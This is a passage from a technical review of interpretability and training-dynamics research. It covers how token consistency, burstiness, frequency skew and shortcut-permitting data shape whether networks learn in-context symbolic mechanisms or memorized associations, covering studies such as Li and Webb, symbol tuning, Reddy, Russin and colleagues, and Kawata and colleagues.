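If the network has learned rules about symbols, those rules should work for any structure that obeys them. Todd and colleagues tested the network on the three eight-element groups missing from its training data, and it did about as well as on the eight-element groups it had trained on.

They also tested structures that are not groups, again with nothing to copy. A quasigroup is a multiplication table in which every element occurs once in each row and column, as in a sudoku, but associativity need not hold. Accuracy on quasigroups reached at most 50% overall, but it rose to 100% with about 50 facts on questions where elimination leaves only one possible answer. This fits the proposed mechanism, because cancellation is valid in every quasigroup. Accuracy was near zero on magmas, whose tables follow no rule.

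The network was also nearly perfect on semigroups when given enough facts. Semigroups are associative but need not have an identity or obey the cancellation law, so this success is harder to explain with the mechanisms the researchers identified.

### Did the changing meanings cause the change in strategy?

Todd and colleagues contrast these mechanisms with the Fourier features of networks that add fixed numbers. But those features come from separate studies with different networks and prompts, and Todd and colleagues did not train a control network on letters with fixed meanings. Tokens with fixed meanings don't guarantee a geometric strategy either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained on addition developed circular representations when numbers were split over several tokens. When each number was a single token, the result depended on the optimizer, the procedure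 that updates the parameters.

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trains one network on both numbers, which keep the same meaning throughout training, and letters, which get new values in every sequence. The sequences assign numbers to letters and end with a sum to compute modulo 59. For example, the answer to "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?" is 36.

The trained network used a variant of the induction head to look up the number for each letter. The first layer linked each number to the letter before it, and the second layer found the number that belonged to the letter in the question. An MLP then added the numbers with Fourier features. The MLP received almost the same input whether the question contained letters or numbers. Run on its own, it added 99.94% of number pairs correctly. The full network also solved 99.4% of test questions whose number pairs the researchers had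 removed from training in every form, including those with letters.

Both mechanisms formed in the same training run, so differences between studies can't explain the contrast. However, the letters here are only names for numbers. The symbolic part looks up a value, and the arithmetic remains geometric. The results from Exoo and colleagues therefore support only part of the inference. A network uses context to look up the values of tokens whose value changes, but it may still compute geometrically if the context supplies tokens with a fixed value.

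### Varying how consistently tokens keep their role

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch and directly varied the consistency of tokens. Each prompt contains an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a second example of the same pattern. After "cat dog dog, sun moon", the answer is "moon", and after "cat dog cat, sun moon", it is "sun".

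In the basic version, any token can fill either role, so the network has to compare the third token with the first two to find the pattern. In the most consistent version, half of the vocabulary occurs only as A and the other half only as B. The network can then identify the pattern from the third token alone. If that token occurs only as B, for example, the pattern must be ABB.

To find out whether a network represented the pattern independently of the tokens, Li and Webb edited its activation *z* at the third position. They subtracted the average activation for ABA prompts and added the average for ABB prompts, or the reverse:

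$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_{ABA} + \hat{e}_{ABB}$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts where the network then gives the answer that the other pattern requires. It fell from 98% when no tokens had a fixed role to almost zero when all did. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near 100%. The researchers varied the tokens' consistency but kept the task and architecture the same, so this is the most direct evidence that consistency affects the mechanism.

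The effect also depends on vocabulary size. Li and Webb tested networks on prompts that reversed the fixed roles, so that tokens trained as A appeared as B. Networks trained entirely on fixed roles failed when the vocabulary had 100 tokens, but with 10,000 tokens, networks answered correctly however many roles had been fixed. Fixed roles therefore make a shortcut possible but not inevitable. Learning the roles of 10,000 tokens one by one is probably harder than learning to compare three positions, much as memorizing many tasks is harder than inferring a rule. If the flip rate is also near zero in these large-vocabulary networks, it can't fully measure symbolic computation, because they solve the reversed prompts without relying on fixed roles.

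Other kinds of diversity had similar effects, even with no fixed roles. The flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Li and Webb measured these rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained the networks with 50 or 100 tokens much longer, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Vocabulary size therefore seems to determine when the symbolic mechanism forms rather than whether it forms. This is the opposite of transience, where an in-context strategy comes first and later fades.

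The architecture mattered less, since a network made only of MLP layers, with no attention, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Nobody has traced how that network represents the pattern. In the transformers, the researchers found attention heads in an early layer that attend from the third token to the matching earlier token and produce nearly the same output for a given pattern whatever the tokens are. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* had described such symbol abstraction heads in pretrained language models, where further heads continue the abstract pattern and retrieve the token that fits. Li and Webb's networks developed only the first of these stages and completed the pattern in a different way.

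The effect was weaker in a task that required matching attributes to entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Giving every token a fixed role as entity or attribute lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%. A fixed role is less useful here because the pairs are new in every prompt, and knowing that "tall" is an attribute doesn't reveal whose it is.

These experiments support the claim that inconsistent tokens favor symbolic mechanisms. But because none of them involves arithmetic, they don't support the more specific claim that Todd and colleagues' network would have formed circles if its letters had kept their meaning. Testing that claim would require training the same network on letters that keep their values in some of the sequences.

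### Tokens that are entirely new

A symbolic rule should also work on tokens that never occurred in training. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Dual Process Learning* with artificial sentences such as "noun is adjective", where a network can either memorize each token's class or infer it in context from the word order. In their main experiments, 10% of the tokens could belong to either class, which limited pure memorizing to 95% accuracy. An in-context solution formed under these conditions, but not when every token had only one class.

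The ability to handle new tokens disappeared as training continued. Anand and colleagues preserved it by replacing all embeddings with random ones every 1,000 steps, so that no embedding kept a meaning for long. Networks trained this way inferred the classes of unseen tokens almost perfectly. If the resets stopped partway through training, a network could memorize the classes of common tokens and still use the context for rare and new ones. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 while replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors, which greatly improved its accuracy on simple syllogisms that contained an unseen token.

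It is tempting to conclude that resets work because they remove stored meanings. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found another reason. Tokens that never occur in the training data end up with nearly identical vectors, so a network can't tell them apart. For two such tokens *i* and *j*, they proved that each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the distance between the vectors the network uses to score them as follows:

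$$\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert_{\text{new}} \le (1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert_{\text{old}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, *r* is the maximum length of the network's final vector, and *p* is the highest probability the network gives to either token. Once the network has learned that these tokens don't occur, *p* is close to zero. For example, with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the distance then shrinks by at least 0.01% per step, and after 50,000 steps less than 1% of it remains.

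The proof doesn't cover AdamW, the optimizer used to train most transformers, but Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse with it. They also found signs of the collapse among the 99 deliberately unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 language models. Resets prevent the collapse by giving the tokens distinct vectors again. To reliably solve logic problems with several unseen symbols, their networks needed either resets or frozen embeddings, along with many different symbols in the training data and an added component for copying.

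Failure on new tokens therefore doesn't show whether the network never learned a symbolic rule or learned one but can't distinguish the symbols. Todd and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because all 16 letters occur in training and only their meanings are new.

### Arbitrary labels in language models

Words in ordinary text mostly keep their meanings, so a language model can often guess a task from its labels. If a prompt lists film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the model can ignore the examples and judge the sentiment. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) prevented this by deleting the instructions from 22 classification data sets and replacing the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of characters. The model then had to compare the examples in the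 prompt to find out what "foo" meant.

They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already trained to follow instructions, for 1,000 to 4,000 steps. They then tested the models on 11 new tasks with labels that were not used in fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size (parameters) | Natural labels and instructions, before → after | Arbitrary labels without instructions, before → after |
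|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

All three models became better at learning from examples alone. The smallest became worse when the labels had their usual meaning, perhaps because the fine-tuning overrode some of what it knew. Symbol tuning also helped with tasks unlike any in the fine-tuning data. On problems that require finding the rule behind a change to a list, such as removing the last element, accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 points for the largest.

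The improvement on list problems suggests that the models learned something more general than how to handle odd labels. But Wei and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so the improvement doesn't show that symbol tuning created or strengthened a symbolic circuit.

Unlike arbitrary labels, flipped labels have a learned meaning that conflicts with their use in the prompt. When "positive" marked the bad reviews in the prompt, the instruction-tuned models scored far below chance because they kept using the word's ordinary meaning. Symbol tuning raised their accuracy by 26.5 to 34 points, but their average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing.

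Later studies found that small models can learn flipped labels, but with difficulty. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model eight flipped examples of film reviews. It followed the flipped labels in 52.6% of its answers and the true ones in 47.4%, so the examples mostly made it unreliable. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters learned some flipped tasks from their prompts. The number of examples may matter. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model adopted flipped sentiment labels, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

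Further training seems to help more reliably than prompting. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped. They did badly with prompting alone and much better after fine-tuning on prompts that contained worked examples. Unlike symbol tuning, this fine-tuning used the swapped-label task itself, so the models could have stored the labels' new meanings in their weights.

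## Repetition and conflict in the data: answering from the weights or from the context

Swapped labels create a conflict between an association stored in a model's weights and one stated in the prompt. Which one the model uses depends partly on how often its training data repeated the same associations, introduced new ones, or contradicted old ones.

### Burstiness, rare classes and skew

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, examined three properties of ordinary text that affect this choice. Text is bursty, meaning that a word tends to occur several times in one document and not at all in most others. It contains a great many rare words. Its word frequencies are also heavily skewed, roughly following a Zipf distribution:

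$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here *x* is a word's rank (1 for the most common word) and the exponent α measures the skew. With α = 0, all words are equally common. Natural languages have an exponent of about 1.

The researchers varied these properties in the handwritten-character task that Singh and colleagues later used to study transience. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight labeled images show the character to be classified, and three others show a second character, so the network can't succeed by naming the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters are chosen at random, so the right label is rarely in the prompt.

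One test used new characters, which the network could label only from the prompt, and the other used characters from training that were missing from the prompt, which it could label only from its weights. Increasing the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. With 90% bursty sequences, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. Networks with 1,600 characters memorized more slowly even when the researchers compared them after equal numbers of exposures per character, so seeing each character less often wasn't the only cause of the weaker in-weights learning. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters.

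Giving each character several possible labels also favored in-context learning, as did using more varied drawings. The second result surprised the researchers, because varied drawings also make it harder to match images within the prompt. Apparently they make memorizing harder still.

In all these experiments, every character was equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Networks could keep both when some characters were more common than others. With 12,800 characters (the originals plus rotated and mirrored versions) and an exponent of 1, the ten most common characters account for 29% of the images, while the character at rank 1,000 accounts for about one image in 10,000. Networks trained on these data memorized the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt. No network memorized the rare characters, whatever the exponent. With an exponent of 3, three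 characters make up 97% of the data, and networks lost in-context learning.

The data alone didn't determine the outcome. Two kinds of recurrent network of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never scored above chance on the in-context test.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller transformer, with two attention layers of one head each and an MLP that chose the label. He replaced the images with random vectors plus noise. He suggests the network learns the two strategies independently, at different rates, until one or both reduce the loss to zero. More classes and more variation within a class slow down memorizing, while more copies in the prompt speed up in-context learning. With an exponent of 1, common classes occur often enough for the network to memorize them, and the many rare classes keep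 training the in-context circuit. Once that circuit works, the loss is near zero for every class and memorizing stops. This would explain why networks never memorize the rare classes.

The in-context circuit was an induction head. Reddy built a model in which the head had only two parameters, one for attention to the previous token and one for matching, and fed into the same kind of MLP. This model reproduced all the effects of the data.

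He also found that forming the head depends on first learning an easier strategy. There were 32 possible labels, and each prompt contained eight. Networks first learned to pick one of the eight at random, which raised accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and only later abruptly formed the head. In his simplified equations, the initial gradient is proportional to the number of possible labels minus the number in the prompt. When every prompt contained all the labels, networks could not improve accuracy by guessing among the labels in the prompt, and only two of six found the in-context solution.

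Later work has refined the idea of burstiness. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates how often a pair of tokens recurs in a context from how reliably the second token follows the first, two properties that Chan and colleagues had increased together. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studies real language tasks, where the examples in a prompt vary in their similarity to the question. It reports that the examples also need to contrast with one another, or the model tends to copy labels indiscriminately. In the bursty sequences of Chan and colleagues, the second frequent character provided this contrast.

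### How memorizing delays the in-context circuit

In Reddy's account, the strategies affect each other only by reducing the loss. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this effect is in a transformer with two attention layers. The network receives a list of token pairs followed by the first token of one pair, such as "ab, gh, cd, g", and has to complete that pair, here with "h".

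Three numbers describe the data. A fraction *f*ᵣ of tokens are rare and get new embeddings in every sequence, so the network can't memorize their partners. Each common token has a usual partner, but with frequency *f*ᵥ the prompt pairs it with a different one. The burstiness *b* is the number of times the relevant pair appears in the prompt.

Most of the learning took place along four directions in the network's weights. Three of them form an induction head, and the fourth maps each common token directly to its usual partner. The memorizing direction grew first. It reduces the loss on its own, whereas the other three have to work together. Once it is strong, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to

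$$\nabla_{\text{context}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{with memorizing}} \approx \big(f_r + (1 - f_r)f_v\big)\,\nabla_{\text{context}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{without memorizing}}$$

The proof relies on the fact that training changes a network only where its answers are wrong. Common tokens with their usual partner make up a share (1 − *f*ᵣ)(1 − *f*ᵥ) of the data. The network already answers these correctly from its weights, so they no longer train the induction head. The factor in the formula is the share of the data that remains. The approximation becomes exact as the memorized associations strengthen and the vocabulary grows.

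For example, if 10% of the tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 5% of the time, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the induction head receives about a seventh of the gradient it would receive without memorization. With 30% rare tokens, it receives about a third. If there are no rare tokens and no unusual partners, the gradient practically disappears.

A second theorem shows that when the prompt contains many other pairs, the gradient for the induction head is proportional to the burstiness *b*, the number of times the relevant pair appears. This is because each copy of that pair provides the same evidence and the other pairs provide none on average. Together, the two theorems explain why repetition within a prompt favors answering from the context, while repetition of the same associations across the data favors answering from the weights.

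Gibson and colleagues also describe one circuit reducing another's gradient, but in their model a gate between the circuits causes the reduction. Here the gradient shrinks because solved examples produce no error. The same reasoning applies in reverse to Reddy's networks, where the induction head solves the rare classes and memorizing stops. Which strategy suppresses the other therefore depends on which comes first. In the model of Musat and colleagues, a single direction strengthens all the memorized pairs at once. Memorizing thousands of varied drawings probably takes much longer, which may be why in-context learning often came first in the image experiments.

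The theorems describe the size of the gradient, not the final strategy, and a weaker gradient delays the induction head but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The analysis also fixes some of the network's weights and treats all common tokens as interchangeable, so it can't show the effect of a full Zipf distribution. Still, the four directions seem to capture the essentials. When the researchers restricted training to these directions, the two abilities developed much as they did in the unrestricted network.

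### Stored ranks and step-by-step reasoning

Recalling a label and copying one are both simple operations. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied the same choice in transitive inference, a task that requires reasoning. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. A network can make this inference in two ways.

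The geometric strategy stores each item's rank as a position along a line in the network's internal vectors and compares the positions of the two items. It needs only one step, but it works only for items whose ranks the network has learned. The other strategy, which the researchers call algebraic, is symbolic. It starts from one of the two items, finds a stated relation that contains it, moves to the neighboring item, and continues until it reaches the other item or an end of the ordering. If it reaches an end, the other item must lie in the opposite direction. This strategy works for any items, but it takes more steps.

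The two strategies make different errors. Let the distance *d* be the number of stated relations that separate the two items, so that neighbors have a distance of 1. If the stored positions are noisy, the network will often confuse neighbors but seldom items far apart. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P_{\text{geometric}} = \Phi(d/\sigma)$$

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The algebraic strategy is more likely to run out of steps when the items are far apart, and then it has to guess:

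$$P_{\text{algebraic}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{steps needed} \le \text{steps available})$$

Russin and colleagues illustrate these formulas with σ = 3, nine items and a budget of one to five steps, each equally likely. Excluding the two items at the ends from the questions, the formulas give these accuracies:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
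| Algebraic | 100% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |

To test the prediction, the researchers trained four-layer transformers on sequences that contained a cue, a question and a shuffled list of relations between neighboring items. Each of the 100 cues stood for a different ordering of the items. The training sequences also demonstrated the reasoning steps. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on a single ordering of seven items, using only questions about neighbors and no reasoning steps.

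When these networks answered questions about the seven familiar items without useful relations in the prompt, their accuracy rose with the distance between the items. On new items whose relations were in the prompt, accuracy fell with distance, and more distant items required more reasoning steps.

The falling curve depends partly on the kind of reasoning the training data demonstrate. Russin and colleagues tried four procedures. In three, distant comparisons needed more steps than close ones. In the fourth, each step stated how the starting item compared with the item reached so far, and distant comparisons needed slightly fewer steps. Falling accuracy is therefore good evidence for one kind of step-by-step reasoning, but its absence wouldn't rule out other kinds.

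Humans showed the same contrast in an experiment with 40 adults. Accuracy rose with distance for a memorized ordering and fell with distance for new orderings shown on the screen. Response times increased with distance only for the new orderings. These are group results, and 22 of the 40 participants individually showed both accuracy trends.

### One hundred orderings with different skew

Russin and colleagues tested how the data affect the choice by training new networks on 100 orderings of the same items and changing only how often each ordering occurred. They trained ten networks with each of 14 Zipf exponents from 0 to 10. With an exponent of 0, every ordering makes up 1% of the data. The most common ordering accounts for 61% with an exponent of 2, 92% with an exponent of 4 and 99.9% with an exponent of 10.

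With little skew, networks were accurate on new orderings in the prompt but poor at recalling trained ones, and strong skew reversed this. Between exponents of about 2 and 4, the same networks did well on both tests, having memorized the frequent orderings while still being able to reason about new ones.

Even with the highest skew, about 90% of the training sequences demonstrated the reasoning steps, so demonstrating a general method wasn't enough for the networks to learn it. This is possibly because a network that always sees the same ordering can complete the steps from memory. In a related experiment that supports this explanation, one ordering occurred in every training sequence, and networks didn't develop reasoning that could override it, however many demonstrations they saw.

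The test of recall drew its questions from the same skewed distribution as the training data. With an exponent of 4, more than nine in ten questions concerned a single ordering. A high score therefore shows only that a network memorized one or a few of the hundred orderings. This matches the finding of Chan and colleagues that networks memorize only the common characters. However, both strategies coexist at exponents of 2 to 4 here, compared with about 1 in their work, so the range depends on the task and on the number of items or orderings. It also depends on the cues. When the researchers replaced all the cues with the same token, recall became worse at intermediate skew, and networks remained good at reasoning from the prompt over a wider range.

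Russin and colleagues explain the overall pattern by the costs of the two strategies. Suppose a learner has to answer *Q* questions. It pays *c*_L to memorize an ordering and *c*_I for each step of inference:

$$C_{\text{geometric}} = c_L D + c_I Q \qquad\qquad C_{\text{algebraic}} = c_I Q\,\bar{d}$$

The average distance in the questions is *d̄*, and *D* is the number of different orderings that the learner can expect to meet:

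$$D = \sum_{m=1}^{100}\big[1 - (1 - p(m))^Q\big]$$

where *p*(*m*) is the frequency of ordering *m*. Among 500 questions, a learner meets about 99 orderings with an exponent of 0, 27 with an exponent of 2 and five with an exponent of 4. Suppose that memorizing an ordering costs as much as 160 inference steps, the value the researchers use in their illustration, and that the average distance is 3.5. Reasoning then costs 1,750 steps regardless of the skew. Memorizing costs about 16,400, 4,900 and 1,300, so it becomes the cheaper strategy somewhere between exponents of 2 and 4.

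The match with the observed range is weak evidence, because the cost of 160 is assumed and a different value would move the crossover. The model also describes what an efficient learner should do rather than what training does. Training didn't penalize these networks for additional reasoning steps, so the amount of computation used at inference can't have influenced their weights directly. The gradient argument of Musat and colleagues offers a more plausible mechanism, in which frequent orderings should stop training the in-context circuit once the network has memorized them. Nobody has measured this in the reasoning networks.

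### Conflicting and separate orderings

When skew is low, the network regularly trains on more of the 100 orderings. This also increases the conflict between them, because they all rank the same items, and an item near the top of one ordering may be near the bottom of another.

Russin and colleagues separated these two effects by fine-tuning their networks on one to ten orderings. In one condition, the orderings ranked the same seven items differently, and a cue indicated which one applied. In the other, every ordering had its own seven items. Adding orderings reduced the practice on each one equally in both conditions. But when the prompt contained no useful relations, accuracy on the first ordering fell more steeply if the orderings conflicted.

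The reason may be geometric. The orderings A, B, C and D, E, F fit on the same line because every item needs only one position. If the second ordering is instead C, A, B, no single arrangement on a line can represent both, so each item's position has to change with the cue. Tokens without a fixed role had a similar effect in Li and Webb's experiments, although here the inconsistency is in the items' ranks.

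The fine-tuning experiment measured only recall, so it shows that conflict makes stored ranks less reliable, but not that conflict builds the ability to reason from the prompt. The evidence for the second claim comes from the networks trained on 100 orderings, where the number of orderings and the conflict between them changed together.

### Disabling one strategy at a time

The distance curves suggest that the networks have two mechanisms, but a single mechanism might produce both curves. Russin and colleagues therefore tried to disable each strategy separately. They used networks for which one ordering had made up 20% of the training data, so that the networks had learned it well but could also reason about others.

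For the geometric strategy, they looked for the rank direction, along which the network's vectors vary with an item's rank in the frequent ordering. They erased it by giving all items the same value along it in every layer. For the algebraic strategy, they identified the two attention heads, out of 32, that attended most to the relevant relations during reasoning. They replaced the output of these context-reading heads with its average.

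| Intervention | Familiar items, answered from the weights | Answers after reasoning over the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Much less accurate | Largely unchanged |
| Ablate two context-reading heads | Unchanged | Much less accurate |

Each intervention impairs one ability and largely spares the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. This is hard to explain with a single mechanism. If only one intervention had an effect, the affected task might just be more fragile. As controls, the researchers erased random directions and ablated other heads.

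Inverting the rank direction instead of erasing it pushed direct answers below chance, and further below for distant items. Writing an unrelated ordering into the direction shifted direct answers toward that ordering, but not answers given after eight reasoning steps. These results are stronger evidence than erasure alone because they show that the network reads specific ranks from this direction.

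The separation between heads was less clear in the networks from the distance experiment. Ablating two randomly chosen heads during fine-tuning and testing impaired reasoning about as much as ablating the two context-reading heads, so the reasoning in those networks seems to be spread over more heads.

Even separate mechanisms can compete during training. The researchers fine-tuned networks that reasoned from the prompt before each answer, once with the context-reading heads intact and once with them removed. Networks without the heads later recalled the ordering better, including pairs they had never practiced. This fits the idea that a working strategy removes the errors another strategy needs to learn, with reasoning holding back memorizing in this case. However, the researchers chose the training settings after inspecting three of the ten networks. Removing the heads also improved recall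 in most of the other settings they tried, but the related finding that reasoning during fine-tuning worsens recall did not hold consistently.

### Stored knowledge against the prompt in language models

Russin and colleagues ran similar tests on 22 open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test stored knowledge, they asked the models to compare familiar items, such as countries by population or animals by weight, without giving any relations in the prompt. To test how the models used context, they listed relations between people's heights in the prompt and asked about two of the people.

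Four models did no better than chance on the first test, so the researchers left them out of this comparison. In 15 of the remaining 18, accuracy rose with distance when the models relied on stored knowledge and fell with distance when they relied on the prompt. The models answered directly, without written reasoning, so the fall in accuracy doesn't establish that they worked through the relations one at a time. The researchers suspect that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before it answers.

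They then gave the models comparisons between familiar items that either matched the real ordering or reversed it, and told them to use only these comparisons. They tested 22 models on five kinds of knowledge, such as country populations and animal weights, for a total of 110 combinations. In 81 of these, models were more accurate when the comparisons matched the real ordering, averaged over all distances and lengths of reasoning. In 98, accuracy on reversed comparisons improved as the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Models that knew the real ordering better tended to do worse on reversed comparisons when they answered directly.

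One of the models, Qwen3-32B, also showed the double dissociation. Erasing the rank direction impaired its answers about familiar items but not its answers after reasoning. Ablating 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the relations in the prompt, impaired only its answers after reasoning. The effect on reasoning was less robust than in the small networks. Ablating only 16 heads impaired reasoning about the populations of US states but not those of countries or cities.

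These results show that language models have the same two abilities, but not that skew or conflict in their training data produced them. The researchers varied the data only for the small transformers, because varying the pretraining data of language models would be difficult.

Comparing popular facts with obscure ones gives indirect evidence about the effect of repetition. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five language models with prompts that contradicted what they had learned. The odds that a model followed the prompt fell by 31% to 40% with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity. A Llama model followed the prompt 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 53.8% of the time for those it was most certain of. These results are consistent with repetition strengthening stored answers, but popular facts also differ from obscure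 ones in other ways. The paper cites an earlier study by Marjanović and colleagues, which found that whether a fact changes over time predicted resistance to the prompt better than popularity did.

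## Data that fit two rules: shortcuts and robust generalization

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, a model's answer shows which of the two it used, but many training sets contain no such conflict. If two rules give the same answer on every training example, the training loss can't favor either. For example, if every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses is also correctly nested, a network trained to recognize correct nesting could just compare the two counts. This is a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data but fails on out-of-distribution inputs (kinds of input the training data did not contain), such as ")(".

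When two rules reach the same final loss, the data still influence which one the network adopts by affecting which it learns faster. The training set may also contain examples of other tasks for which only one of the rules is useful.

### Texture and shape in photographs

An early example comes from image recognition. A photograph of a cat shows both the animal's shape and its fur, so a network can often classify it by either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) separated the two cues by giving a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People mostly go by shape, but a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

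They then trained the same kind of network on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains the same photographs redrawn in various artistic styles. In these images, shape still indicates the class but texture no longer does, and the network learned to rely on shape. It also classified images with distortions such as noise and blur more accurately.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and Hutmacher (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found no clear correlation between how strongly networks rely on shape and how well they handle distortions. They concluded that the variety of styles in the training data improves robustness directly and that the preference for shape is a byproduct. So although the new data changed the network's strategy and made it more robust, the improvement is not evidence that relying on shape is the more robust strategy.

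### Copying by position or by content

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task simple enough to calculate which rule a network will learn. In every sequence, a special token called the trigger occurs twice, and the network has to predict the token that follows its second occurrence. This is always the token that followed the first. With T for the trigger, O for the output token and dots for random filler, a training sequence looks like this:

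· · · T O · · · T → O

Every training sequence has the same number of filler tokens, ℓ, before the first trigger as between the O and the second trigger. The O is therefore at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger at position 2ℓ + 3, so the network can solve every training example by copying the token halfway back. For example, if the second trigger is at position 9, the answer is at position 5. An induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it, also solves every example.

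The two rules give different outputs when the amounts of filler are unequal. With one filler token at the start and five in the middle, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the O is now at position 3. The induction head copies the O, while the positional shortcut copies a filler token from position 5.

Which rule the network learns depends on how much ℓ varies during training. If *q*_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ, the max-sum ratio is

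$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

If ℓ is always 3, the maximum and the sum are the same, and *R* is 1. If ℓ takes each value from 3 to 8 equally often, *R* is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or 0.27. If ℓ takes each value from 10 to 15 equally often, *R* is 0.20. *R* therefore falls when the range of lengths gets wider or when a range of the same width moves toward longer sequences.

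The ratio comes from an analysis of how training begins. Kawata and colleagues used a one-layer transformer that receives the identity of the previous token along with each token, so that a single layer is enough for an induction head. They trained it by updating each of its two weight matrices just once, with a large step. The update creates associations of two kinds:

- A positional association links the second trigger's position, 2ℓ + 3, to the halfway position. Its strength is proportional to *q*_ℓ/ℓ.
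- A content association links a trigger to the token that follows an earlier copy of it. Its strength is proportional to the sum of *q*_ℓ/ℓ over all lengths.

The factor 1/ℓ appears because untrained attention gives every position the same weight, so each position counts for less in a longer sequence. Each filler length creates a different positional association, but all filler lengths strengthen the same content association. *R* is the strength of the strongest positional association relative to the content association.

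If there are several possible triggers, each needs its own content association, which receives only part of the training signal. The positional associations receive all of it, because they work for any trigger. Kawata and colleagues proved that there are two thresholds for *R*, both inversely proportional to the number of triggers. The trained network copies correctly for every combination of filler lengths that fits into its context if *R* is below the lower threshold, and fails on some combinations if *R* is above the higher one. This holds for unlimited data and, with high probability, for a large enough finite sample.

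More variety in the data therefore doesn't always favor the general rule. In the image tasks of Reddy and of Chan and colleagues, adding classes favored copying from the prompt because it slowed memorization. Here, adding triggers makes copying by content harder to learn without affecting the shortcut. Varying the filler length does favor the general rule, because the shortcut depends on that length.

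### The cost in context length

Longer training sequences are more expensive, because attention compares every position with every other and the cost of processing a sequence grows with the square of its length. Suppose there are five triggers and *R* has to be at most 1/5. (The theorem only establishes that the threshold is proportional to 1/5, but Kawata and colleagues make the same simplification.) Three ways to choose the lengths satisfy this condition at very different costs:

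| Filler lengths in training | *R* | Average of ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 83, equally often | 0.20 | 2,338 |
| 5 to 12, equally often | 0.20 | 77.5 |
| 1 to 5, with shares of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 | 0.20 | 15 |

Giving equal shares to lengths starting at 1 is inefficient because short sequences produce strong positional associations, and it takes many long sequences to outweigh them. Kawata and colleagues proved that the choice that minimizes computation per sequence makes each length's share proportional to the length, up to the number of triggers, *N*. All the positional associations then have the same strength. The average of ℓ² is *N*(*N* + 1)/2, compared with 1 if every sequence has a single filler token in each gap. The calculation leaves out how many sequences the network needs, and the best choice might be different if that were included.

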